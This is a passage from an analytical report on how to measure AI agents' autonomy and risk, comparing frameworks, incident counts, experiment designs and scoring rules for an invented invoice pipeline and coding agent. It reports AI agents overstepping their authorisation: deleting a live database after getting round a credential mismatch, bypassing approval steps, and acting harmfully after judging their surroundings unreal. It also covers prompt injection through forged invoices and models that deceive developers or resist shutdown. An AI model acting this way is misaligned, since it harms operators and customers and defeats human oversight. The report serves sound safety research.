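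There is some evidence that operators are this cautious. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) cites a survey in which 68% of those who had deployed agents restricted them, typically to at most ten steps before a person intervened. But when Cihon and colleagues scored ten AutoGen applications from the applications' code, those with freer orchestration tended to allow broader actions. If operators give their freest agents the most power, usage data will exaggerate the harm that freedom itself causes.

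An analyst could reduce this bias by comparing free agents with workflows on jobs with similar stakes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) uses a similar method to study whether expert users succeed more often, comparing sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, subject and month. Comparing agents with workflows this way would still miss anything operators know about their jobs that isn't in the records, such as which customer would sue over a mistake.

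### Newer data and other companies

The same June 2026 report also comes closest to updating the February figures. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Claude took about 16 actions per prompt when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions.

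This measure is closer to control-flow autonomy than the February score, because it attributes particular choices. But the report has no risk scores. It also excludes sessions that run without a user present, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity. Those sessions would be especially useful for studying risk, since nobody is there to interrupt the agent.

Outside researchers may eventually be able to fill some of these gaps. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three groups designed their own studies. Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analysed the aggregate results independently. A group could use the same arrangement to request risk and autonomy scores for every cluster, separated by type of task.

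Comparable figures from other companies are scarce. Stein brings together usage studies of products from Microsoft, OpenAI, Perplexity and the model marketplace OpenRouter. The studies show what kinds of work people do, and some show in which countries. Stein found no studies that distinguished the agents in use by how directly they could affect the world.

Stein examined 177,436 public tools built for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of these tools support medium-stakes work, but tools for financial transactions are growing fast. A download doesn't show that an agent ever used the tool. Stein also treats autonomy as depending on how a developer configures an agent, separate from its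 tools. The data therefore show that agents' reach has grown, but not whether the freest agents have the most reach.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses another company's Claude Code records to measure how long agents run. The median session lasted one minute, and the longest 0.1% lasted at least 94 minutes. But running time is a weak guide to harm, since the agent that deleted PocketOS's live database did so in seconds.

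### Counting incidents

Incident collections start from harm rather than usage. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) assigns each event one of four levels: assistant, copilot that needs approval, semi-autonomous or fully autonomous. It also records whether anyone suffered the reported consequence, so a demonstrated flaw like EchoLeak doesn't count as realised harm. *The Law of Stop* (2026) covers a longer period. It codes how autonomous the system was in each of 1,400 entries from the AI Incident Database, which go back to 2003.

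Such counts can't be turned into incident rates, because nobody knows how many runs ended without an incident. Suppose a collection has 60 incidents with fully autonomous agents and 20 with agents that wait for approval. If the autonomous agents completed ten times as many runs, they caused fewer incidents per run. Anthropic's usage data can't supply the missing totals, because they cover only one company's models and are based on a different measure of autonomy.

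The Registry assigns each incident a level of autonomy based on the most independent action in the event. If an agent that normally waits for approval gets around that requirement, its incident may therefore count as fully autonomous. The harm would then be attributed to high autonomy, even though the fault was a broken approval step.

Incidents also have to become public before anyone can count them, and incident databases miss many of the public ones. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) compared entries with "agent" in the title in two leading databases. One had 20 and the other 16, but only six incidents were in both. The researchers eventually assembled 695 incidents to classify how people's dealings with agents go wrong. Reporters are likely to cover an agent that deletes a live database, but a pipeline that slightly overpays a thousand suppliers may never appear in any incident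 database.

### An experiment that could answer the question

To separate autonomy's effect on risk from the effects of other factors that usually accompany it, researchers would have to set agents' level of autonomy themselves. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that this is possible, because developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy without changing its capabilities or environment.

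The invoice pipeline could serve as a test case. Researchers would use one model, one set of invoices and a simulated bank, and vary four things independently.

| What varies | More restrictive setting | Less restrictive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Control flow | The three-line program calls the model once for each email | The model chooses its own steps, with the same functions and credentials |
| Permissions | `pay` accepts only listed supplier accounts | `pay` accepts any account |
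| Reversibility | Payments wait 48 hours, and staff can cancel them | Payments leave at once |
| Untrusted input | Staff write every invoice | Outsiders write some, and attackers revise those that fail |

Four choices with two settings each make 16 combinations. For each, the researchers would measure H, the average amount of money missing from the simulated bank after any cancellations. They would also count genuine invoices left unpaid, because a system could keep H at zero by paying nobody.

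The effect of control flow would then be:

E = (1/8) × Σ [H(agent, s) − H(program, s)]

Here s stands for each of the eight combinations of the other three settings (permissions, reversibility and exposure to untrusted input). The agent and the program in each pair have the same s, so the difference between them comes from who chooses the steps. The researchers would calculate the effects of the other three settings in the same way and compare all four.

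Freedom might add almost no risk when `pay` accepts only listed accounts and a great deal when it accepts any, so the researchers would need to report each combination as well as the averages. The comparison also depends on how far apart the settings are. If the restrictive version of `pay` allowed only £10 a day, permissions would look far more important than if it allowed £10,000. A fair comparison needs settings that operators really use, which usage studies can identify.

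If one setting caused harm in 1% of runs and the other in 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Every run counts towards all four comparisons, so the whole experiment would need only about 4,600 runs, or fewer than 300 for each combination. Detecting rarer harms or reliably testing how the settings interact would take many more runs. The invoices would also have to vary, because 300 runs on one invoice would mostly repeat the same result.

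This design works only for tasks that a fixed program can do, so it would provide little evidence about open-ended bug fixing, where freedom is most useful and nobody can write the steps in advance. The simulation would also have to be convincing, because Claude models have taken harmful actions after concluding that their surroundings weren't real.

### How close existing experiments come

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) uses the same kind of design, with three factors and eight combinations. The researchers varied whether they gave the agent urgent goals, removed the user's prohibitions from its working context partway through, and offered it a tool that would let it cross a forbidden line. The agent always had a safe way to finish the task. Offering the tool is similar to widening permissions, but control flow is not one of the factors.

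*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) comes closest to measuring the causes of real harm. It rebuilt incidents involving agents, ran five models through them and changed one suspected cause at a time. In all five models, unchecked authority led to more harm than untrusted instructions did. With GPT-5.6-luna, for example, the rates were 32% and 7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 sessions with untrusted instructions, but caused harm in 26% of the sessions without an attacker.

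These results support checking permissions before looking for attackers. However, almost all the harm from injected instructions came from attacks that did not copy a publicly known exploit. The models may have learned to resist known attacks, in which case the low rates for untrusted input would understate the risk from new ones. Since the study starts from incidents with agents, it also can't show whether a fixed program doing the same job would have caused less harm.

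Agents that are all free to choose their steps can still differ in how often they do things their user hasn't authorised. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes another benchmark, AuthorizationBench, which Zhang, Huang and two colleagues published in October. They gave 286 tasks to four models, each in three kinds of orchestration code and at two levels of reasoning effort, for 6,864 runs in all. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 set-ups, even though the tasks were identical and the agents had similar freedom. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions (17.6%). Overstepping isn't always harmful, though, and the benchmark didn't include fixed workflows.

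The AgentDojo tests of planning before reading outside text vary the control flow while keeping the tasks and the text the same. But they measure whether attacks succeed, not how much damage remains afterwards, and they don't vary permissions or reversibility independently.

Ma and colleagues' twelve tasks would be a good starting point for the missing comparison, because a programmer could write each task's protective step into a fixed workflow. Researchers would need to add those workflows, vary what the tools can access and undo, and put attackers' text in some of the files.

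## Which dimensions do researchers use to describe AI agents?

Researchers have to describe a system by several properties instead of one rank if they want to vary control flow, permissions, reversibility and untrusted input separately. Robotics engineers reached a similar conclusion long before language models could use tools. In 2003 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began working with other government bodies on a common scale of autonomy for unmanned vehicles. By the time the results appeared in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007), the group had renamed its central concept from "levels of autonomy" to "Contextual Autonomous Capability", which has three axes: the complexity of the mission, the complexity of the environment, and the vehicle's independence from people. A robot lawnmower and a robot that searches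 collapsed buildings may need equally little help from an operator but differ greatly on the other two axes.

In a paper from the same project, Messina and Albus describe separate levels for a subsystem, a complete system and a system of systems. This would help with nested designs. For example, an invoice pipeline with a small agent inside its extraction step could have one level as a whole and another for that step.

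NIST's three axes describe what a vehicle can do on its own, not how much harm it could do, so an armed vehicle and an unarmed one could get the same scores. Some later proposals for AI agents also include what a system can affect.

### Four dimensions with six levels each

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compared seven definitions of an AI agent, published between 1995 and 2024, and settled on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Each runs from 0 to 5, and a system's four levels make up its agentic profile. The levels described here come from the April 2025 preprint. *Nature* published a later version in August 2026.

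Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction or control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted its levels from the scale for self-driving cars. Goal complexity is how complicated a goal the agent can pursue. For example, choosing the right interest rate for a national economy is a more complex goal than switching off a light. Generality is the range of tasks and settings in which an agent works well.

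| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as its principal dictates | No goal | No useful ability in any domain |
| 1 | Does one task automatically, and the principal directly oversees the rest | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One speciality, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does several tasks automatically, with the principal ready to take over | One goal that needs a more complex series of actions | A group of closely related tasks |
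| 3 | Does most tasks, but needs the principal's input on critical decisions | Breaks a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Several domains that need different abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks in certain circumstances | Balances and orders many subgoals | Most domains of human thinking |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight or control | Creates its own goals without limit | All domains of human thinking |

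The autonomy levels combine how much the system decides with how closely its principal (whoever it acts for) supervises it, although the two can vary separately. The invoice pipeline does a single task automatically, which fits level 1, but nobody oversees its payments.

### What an agent can affect

Efficacy is an agent's ability to perceive its environment and change it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel determine an agent's level of efficacy from how much it can change and the kind of environment it works in. A simulated environment has controlled boundaries and can often be reset. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people. In a physical environment, it acts on objects directly, and its effects may be permanent.

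| Environment | Observation only | Minor impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Apart from the observation-only column, the matrix follows a simple rule. If we number the impact levels 1 to 3 and the environments 1 to 3, then:

efficacy = impact + environment − 1

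Complete control of a simulation therefore gets the same level, E.3, as a minor effect on the physical world. But the expected-harm formula multiplies its factors, so if nothing leaves the simulation, an agent inside it does no outside harm, however much it controls. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the matrix as a rough guide whose weightings may need adjusting. They suggest that speed of action, scale of impact or reversibility could be added as dimensions.

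A program that makes a bank transfer doesn't fit neatly into any of the three environments, because the transfer is real, no person carries it out, and the program doesn't handle any physical object. This gap is serious because most agents now in use act on the world through software.

A system that seems only to read may still leak what it reads, as the link-following attack on the Claude chatbot showed. A rater would also have to check for ways a system could leak data before giving it a zero as observation-only.

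Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest a more exact measure of impact called "empowerment", which is how much an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. It runs from 0, where nothing the agent does affects its later inputs, to 1. Impact is minor below about 0.33 and comprehensive from about 0.67 upwards.

Empowerment measures an agent's control over the part of the world it can observe, but the harm may happen elsewhere. It would therefore badly understate the invoice pipeline's risk. The pipeline's model gets no feedback about what happened to the money, so its empowerment is close to 0. The coding agent gets back the result of every file it changes and every program it runs, so its empowerment would be much higher.

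### Profiles of four systems

To show how the profiles work, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated four systems.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, as a stand-alone chatbot | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

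AlphaGo and Claude have the same level of autonomy, but AlphaGo can affect only a game of Go, while Claude can operate a computer and call other software. ChatGPT-3.5 has less autonomy than AlphaGo but more efficacy, because it can influence what people think and do.

The four systems form six pairs, five of which differ in autonomy. In four of those five, the more autonomous system also has more efficacy. The exception is ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo. A defender of the ladders would expect this pattern, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel chose the systems as illustrations, so the count is weak evidence about agents in general.

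The profiles also show that a system can be less general without being less dangerous. The self-driving car has the highest efficacy of the four, although it can do fewer kinds of task than either chatbot.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use each dimension for a different purpose in governance. Autonomy indicates how closely people should monitor a system. Periodic review may be enough at A.1, while a system at A.4 may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. Goal complexity indicates how hard it is to check that the system is doing what people want. A person can compare an automatic summary with one written by hand, but a long plan that balances several aims is much harder to judge. Generality indicates whether rules for one industry will be enough.

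They tie the level of risk to efficacy, which they call a "loose proxy" for an agent's causal power. On their account, then, a regulator who knew only a system's autonomy would know how closely to watch it, but not how much damage to expect.

A profile can also change while the underlying model stays the same. New tools can increase efficacy, and memory can increase goal complexity by letting the agent carry out plans over a longer time. Better reasoning can increase both autonomy and goal complexity. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore recommend reassessing agents regularly in each setting where people use them.

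### Open-ended tasks and direct effects

Researchers had already proposed several dimensions in 2023, when few of today's agents existed. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, argue against the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They associate greater agency with four characteristics:

- Underspecification: the system can achieve a goal although nobody has told it exactly how.
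- Directness of impact: its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- Goal-directedness: it acts as if its purpose were to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead.

They give the example of reviewing the research on a topic. With a search engine, a person has to write the queries, choose the papers and take notes. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the rest itself.

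Underspecification is close to control-flow autonomy, and directness of impact is close to the absence of human approval. Including both makes the scheme more precise than a single scale, but it still leaves out what a system can reach. Chan and colleagues say that many factory robots are autonomous but lack agency, because they work strictly within a factory and affect only the product they are making. That judgement depends on the robots' limited reach, which is not one of the four characteristics.

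Reach matters for one of Chan and colleagues' policy suggestions, which is that society might set a threshold of agency and keep systems above it out of sectors such as finance, health care and criminal justice. Robodebt would probably have fallen below the threshold because, although it sent out debt notices directly, it followed fixed rules and made no long-term plans. Chan and colleagues recognise that automated decision-making causes many of the same harms. They also warn that many small decisions can together do great damage, and cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to rising rents across the United States. A threshold of agency would do little to prevent that kind of harm.

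In the first AI Agent Index, Casper and colleagues used these four characteristics to explain why agents bring new risks. A chatbot often does harm only when a person acts on what it writes, while an agent can hack a website itself.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, has a scheme closer to NIST's. It defines "agenticness" by four components: the complexity of a system's goals, the complexity of its environment, its ability to adapt to unexpected events, and how far it can work without supervision. Only adaptability has no clear counterpart among NIST's axes. The paper treats generality as a separate concept, although its description of goal complexity includes how wide a range of goals a system can achieve.

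Shavit and colleagues mainly want to decide who should be accountable when an agent does harm. In their example, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late to get a refund. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, and the company that deployed the agent could have required approval for purchases. The user could have refused to let it buy anything, and the airline could have required a person's consent.

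Requiring approval would lower the agent's agenticness score because it would reduce the agent's ability to work without supervision. A ban on buying flights would prevent the same loss but leave the score almost unchanged, because the agent could still pursue complex goals in complex settings and adapt to surprises.

Shavit and colleagues cover permissions and reversibility in their advice instead. They recommend that people approve large, irreversible payments, and that actions people review only afterwards be easier to undo. An operator following this advice would have to assess each action separately, because the agenticness score doesn't show which actions are dangerous.

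### Autonomy as a design choice

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* uses one dimension, the user's role in the work. At its five levels, the user is an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. The paper uses the same model, tools, computer and request at every level to show that a developer can choose among them. In its example, the user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022, and the agent can browse the web, run code and write documents.

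| Level | How the agent handles the request |
|---|---|
| L1, user as operator | The user does the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarises reports when asked |
| L2, user as collaborator | They divide the work, and the user can take over any part of it |
| L3, user as consultant | The agent plans and does the research, and asks the user for advice and preferences |
| L4, user as approver | The agent asks only for things like passwords or confirmation of the report's format |
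| L5, user as observer | The agent produces the whole report, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's agency, which includes the tools it can use, from its autonomy. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it may have high autonomy if it runs in the background without supervision. An agent that has many tools but often stops to ask its user for advice has more agency and less autonomy.

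Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would cover a particular model, set of tools and environment. A developer who gave the agent a new tool for changing a database would need to renew the certificate, even if the user's role stayed the same. An inspector could therefore use the certificate to spot a change in permissions that the level wouldn't show.

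They also warn against treating L4, where an agent needs its user's approval, as safe. If approval takes a single click, an agent that needs it to earn money poses similar risks to one that can earn money entirely alone. Anthropic's study of permission prompts supports this, since few testers refused a dangerous command.

Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level by first giving it tasks without any help, then allowing a little more user involvement each round until it reaches a chosen success rate. An agent that succeeds alone is at L5, one that needs approvals is at L4, and so on.

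This test doesn't quite match their definition of autonomy, which depends on the agent's *design*. If the required success rate were 99.5% and the invoice pipeline misread 1% of emails, it would fail the test when working alone and get a level below L5, even though nobody helps it while it runs. The test would measure how much supervision a system needs, which can differ from how much its design provides. A large gap between the two would be a useful warning.

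### Reading agency inside the model

Where Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as something a developer designs around a model, Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose to measure agency in the model itself. They use three dimensions:

- Preference rigidity: how consistently the system keeps the same preferences across tasks.
- Independent operation: how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking for clarification.
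- Goal persistence: how far it keeps pursuing a goal when its first attempts fail.

They would measure these with linear probes, which are simple mathematical tests that detect a property in a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Earlier researchers had used such probes to read and adjust a chatbot's assumptions about its user's age, gender, education and social status. Boddy and Joseph want a similar "agency slider" for each of the three dimensions. At selected layers of the model, the program would make this change:

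h ← h + αv

Here h is the model's activations, v is the direction in them that a probe has linked to the dimension, and α is the strength of the adjustment. A controller would change α until another probe's reading matched the operator's chosen value on a scale from −1 to 1.

Boddy and Joseph report no experiments with these sliders, so it is still unknown whether they would work. Their appeal is that a model's internal activations might be harder to fake than its answers. If they do work, regulators could test models before release, limit agency in particular industries or cap it for all developers, and insurers could charge more for systems with more agency.

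The other frameworks mostly leave out goal persistence. Measuring it might have given some warning about the agent at PocketOS, which found another way to continue when a credential didn't match. It might also have predicted some of the differences between models in Ma and colleagues' experiment on failed safety checks.

The same evidence casts doubt on Boddy and Joseph's suggestion that agents in critical infrastructure could have low independence but high goal persistence, for the sake of reliability. Persistence is useful after a temporary network fault but may do serious damage after a failed backup. A single setting for persistence might not be able to separate the two cases.

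A probe also can't detect what the model is connected to. The same model could have identical activations whether it is extracting payment details for a live bank account or a test account. An insurer would have to examine the rest of the system to tell which customer could lose money. Boddy and Joseph would partly account for this by charging the highest premiums to high-agency systems in sensitive areas, but the invoice pipeline might still look cheap to insure because its model shows little agency.

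### Where the two invented systems change places

The invoice pipeline rates lower than the coding agent on most dimensions of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles and on most of Chan and colleagues' characteristics. This report's ratings are new and involve some judgement.

| Dimension | Invoice pipeline | Coding agent in a container | Which is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.1 | A.4 | Coding agent |
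| Efficacy | E.3 | E.2 | Invoice pipeline |
| Goal complexity | GC.1 | GC.3 | Coding agent |
| Generality | G.1 | G.2 | Coding agent |
| Underspecification | Low | High | Coding agent |
| Directness of impact | High | Low outside the container | Invoice pipeline |
| Goal-directedness | Low | High | Coding agent |
| Long-term planning | None | Moderate | Coding agent |

Each framework has one dimension on which the pipeline rates higher than the coding agent. This is because the pipeline pays out money without human intervention, while the coding agent's patches affect customers only after somebody adds them to the company's software. Anyone who counted the dimensions on which each system rated higher would conclude that the coding agent was riskier, and would miss the reason the pipeline loses more money.

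The reversal on directness is fairly secure, but the reversal on efficacy is not, because reasonable raters could disagree about which system has more. The pipeline gets E.3 if a rater treats a bank transfer as a minor action in a physical environment because its effect is direct and lasting. If the rater chose the mediated environment instead, the pipeline would get E.2 and tie with the coding agent. The coding agent's E.2 assumes an intermediate impact inside its container, but the agent can rewrite any file there, so a rater could call its impact comprehensive and give it E.3.

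If the operator now gave the coding agent live credentials for the customer database, its efficacy would rise, perhaps to E.4, because its actions would no longer stay inside a simulation. Its other three levels and its place on Hugging Face's ladder would stay the same. In the earlier example, this change greatly increased the expected harm, and the profile would at least show that something had changed.

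Adding good backups would then remove most of that harm, but the profile might not change at all. Reversibility affects efficacy only through the type of environment, and the database would still be live and the agent could still damage it.

Feng and colleagues' levels wouldn't separate the two invented systems. Both are at L5, because nobody guides or approves what either system does while it runs. Feng and colleagues do say that developing an L5 agent may be justified in a closed environment that keeps its effects from the outside world. To apply that exception, an inspector would have to examine the environment as well as the level.

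### What the frameworks cover

The frameworks use similar words for different things, so comparing them by the properties that affect harm is more useful than comparing the names of their dimensions.

| Property | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Chan and colleagues | Shavit and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | Boddy and Joseph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the next step | Part of autonomy | Underspecification | Partly, through adaptability | Partly, through who plans the work | Part of independent operation |
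| Human approval | Part of autonomy | Directness of impact | Independent execution | The basis of the scale | Part of independent operation |
| Permissions | Part of efficacy | No | Partly, through use of several tools | Kept separate as agency | No |
| Reversibility | Partly, through the type of environment | No | Only in the advice | No | No |
| Untrusted input | No | No | No | No | No |
| Goals | Goal complexity | Goal-directedness and long-term planning | Goal complexity | No | Goal persistence |
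| Generality | Generality | No | Partly, through the range of goals | No | No |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cover the most, but they use one dimension for both whether a person must approve the system's actions and whether the system chooses its next step. Adding an approval step and replacing an agent with a fixed program might therefore each lower a system's autonomy by one level, although the two changes prevent different failures. Chan and colleagues separate approval from next-step choice but leave out permissions.

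Researchers don't agree on what an agent is either. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers on governing agentic AI and found no accepted definition. It excluded 33 works that weren't peer-reviewed, a rule that would also exclude many company white papers. One of the 21 papers, *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted* (Bent, 2025), proposes minimum requirements for calling a system an agent, then describes systems on five dimensions: interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal complexity, and coherence over time. None of the five is specifically about reversibility or attackers.

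### Why are attackers missing?

If the invoice pipeline accepted only invoices written by the company's own staff, its expected loss from outside attacks would fall to almost nothing, but none of its ratings in the five frameworks would change. Whether this is a fault depends partly on what each framework is for.

Chan and colleagues are concerned about harm that builds up across society, people gradually losing the power to govern themselves, and control passing to a few technology companies. None of this requires an attacker. For example, a recommendation system may learn to change what its users want because that keeps them on the site longer. How a system pursues its objective matters more for predicting that kind of harm than who can send it messages.

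Their purpose explains less well why they leave out reversibility. They describe delayed harms as potentially long-lasting and hard to fix, which is what a measure of reversibility would record. Reversibility would be difficult to rate, since nobody can test in advance whether a society could recover from a bad change, but that doesn't make it unimportant.

Boddy and Joseph leave attackers out for a similar reason. They worry about a model that deceives its developers or resists being shut down, which would be dangerous even if everything it read were trustworthy. They do want tests to check that a system stays controllable under adversarial conditions. But their purpose doesn't justify leaving attackers out when they turn to insurance, because an insurer has to pay for stolen money whether or not the model that sent it was persistent.

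Shavit and colleagues expect protecting agents from hijacking to be a significant challenge that needs new practices, and say that none of their own practices covers it. They leave this work to others, though their focus on accountability doesn't require them to. If a stranger's email makes an agent send money abroad, somebody still has to decide whether the developer, the deploying company or the user should have prevented it.

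Feng and colleagues' scale of user involvement is clearly useful for designing software, and a scale for that purpose doesn't need to cover attackers. But they also want certificates to help people assess risk. They say that more autonomous agents can be attacked in more ways, and mention the passwords that L4 agents may store. Access to passwords is a permission, though, which a developer could give to an agent at any level.

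Leaving out exposure to attackers is hardest to defend in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's framework, because they want safeguards to match a system's risk. Their efficacy dimension already depends on a system's surroundings, and they argue that the same model can have very different profiles in different settings. This weakens the possible defence that exposure belongs to the surroundings and not to the agent.

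A better defence of using only four dimensions is that it keeps the profile simple. Four dimensions with six levels each already allow 6^4, or 1,296, profiles, and two more would raise the number to 46,656. But the two additions could be yes-or-no questions about whether outsiders can write what the model reads and whether the operator can undo the system's most harmful action. Even these rough answers would separate the pipeline from the coding agent more clearly than their levels of generality do.

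Security researchers start with threats. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) classifies research on agent security by six dimensions, including the trust boundary, the capabilities at risk, and where a defence takes effect. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) records the boundaries where information, authority or state passes between parts of a system that don't fully trust each other, such as an agent and an outside service. Both schemes can describe the email that reaches the invoice pipeline. However, they classify threats and studies of threats, so they don't directly provide a profile for comparing two products.

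Shi and colleagues rate the risk of individual actions instead of whole systems. The rating depends on how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to undo, and how far its effects could spread, but not on who chose the action. They would allow an action only if its risk is within the system's current level of trust. A payment from the pipeline would rate high because it is hard to undo, while editing a file in the coding agent's container would rate low on all three criteria.

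*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a profile for each agent, covering its purpose and functions, the tools it may use, the data it may read, and the behaviour its operator forbids. The same input can then be acceptable for one agent and suspicious for another. An agent that analyses security threats may have good reason to study a prompt injection, but a travel planner does not.

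A forged invoice would still fit most of the pipeline's profile, because the pipeline's purpose is to pay suppliers, `pay` is one of its tools, and it is supposed to read emailed invoices. To prevent a payment to the attacker, the operator would have to add a more specific limit to the profile, such as a list of approved supplier accounts.

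## How can several dimensions be combined into one risk rating?

A company with hundreds of AI systems and a few reviewers has to decide which systems to inspect or restrict first. If the invoice pipeline scores higher on one dimension and the coding agent scores higher on three, the separate scores don't show which should come first. Organisations therefore combine the scores into one number or tier, and the rule they use to combine them can change which system looks riskier.

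### Four rules

Suppose a reviewer scores a system on several dimensions, s₁, s₂ and so on, and a higher score always means more risk. Most schemes combine the scores using one of the following rules or a mixture of them.

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Average | R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …, where the weights w add up to 1 |
| Product | R = s₁ × s₂ × … |
| Worst score | R = max(s₁, s₂, …) |
| Fixed condition | Top tier if a stated condition holds, whatever the other scores are |

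In an average, low scores can offset a high one. The worst-score rule avoids this by using only the highest score. A fixed condition can also apply to a combination of properties. Meta's Rule of Two, for example, requires supervision for an agent that has all three properties the rule lists.

The table below scores the invented systems from 1 to 3 on four properties. A system meets the fixed condition if it scores 3 for permissions and at least 2 for untrusted input. The scores are new and involve some judgement.

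| System | Control flow | Permissions | Irreversibility | Untrusted input | Average | Product | Worst score | Condition met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice pipeline | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.25 | 18 | 3 | Yes |
| Coding agent in a container | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.75 | 6 | 3 | No |
| Same agent, live credentials, no backups | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.75 | 54 | 3 | Yes |
| Same agent, live credentials, backups | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 36 | 3 | Yes |

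The average and the product both put the pipeline above the contained agent. The worst score gives all four systems the same rating. Under the condition, only the contained agent can avoid the top tier.

These averages give every property the same weight. If control flow counted for more than 40%, with the rest split equally, the contained agent would score higher than the pipeline. The choice of dimensions also affects the result. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions, the levels given earlier average 1.5 for the pipeline and 2.75 for the coding agent, because only efficacy measures what a system can affect. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't suggest averaging these dimensions.

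Even with equal weights, the average and the product both wrongly rate the agent with backups as riskier than the pipeline. In the earlier example, the agent's expected harm was £2,590 a month and the pipeline's was £5,240. One reason for the error is that recovering 30% of a stolen payment and recovering 90% of the damage to a database both score 2 for irreversibility.

The more scores an average includes, the less each one counts. *MI9* (2025) averages twelve criteria, four each for autonomy, adaptability and continuity, into an index from 0 to 1. Moving one criterion from its lowest score to its highest raises the index by only 0.083.

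*AURA* (2025) partly addresses this by reporting the variance of the scores next to their weighted sum. If the sum is low but the variance is high, one or two of the scores may be high. But the variance doesn't show which ones. In the table above, it is 0.69 for both the pipeline and the contained agent, although the pipeline scores high on permissions and untrusted input and the agent scores high on control flow.

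### TrustX: the worst score decides

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) is meant for organisations that build their own agents. A reviewer scores twelve dimensions from 1 to 3, and the scheme is designed so that low scores cannot offset a high one. The last two columns show the rubric applied to the invented systems.

| Dimension | Score of 1 | Score of 3 | Invoice pipeline | Coding agent in a container |
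|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is involved in every action | No real-time oversight | 3 | 3 |
| Decision scope | One task | The whole enterprise | 1 | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Continuous feedback loops | 1 | 2 |
| Action authority | Reading or advising | Carrying out transactions | 3 | 2 |
| System reach | One internal system | Third-party systems | 3 | 1 |
| Blast radius | One user | The enterprise or the public | 2 | 1 |
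| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory | 1 | 2 |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Irreversible or cascading | 2 | 1 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Directs fleets of agents | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Public data | Regulated or most valuable data | 2 | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | None | Harm builds up across sessions | 1 | 1 |
| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several tools or external routes | 1 | 1 |
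| Average | | | 1.75 | 1.5 |

The reviewer also picks one of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels, L1 to L5. The tier then follows from these rules:

- Tier 3, high risk: any dimension scores 3, or the agent is at L5.
- Tier 2, medium risk: the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5. L3 or L4 can also lift a borderline case into this tier.
- Tier 1, low risk: every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.

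Under these rules the average never changes the result, although Liu and colleagues say that it helps to separate low risk from medium. If every score is 1, the average is also 1, and a single score of 2 is enough to put the system in Tier 2, whatever the average.

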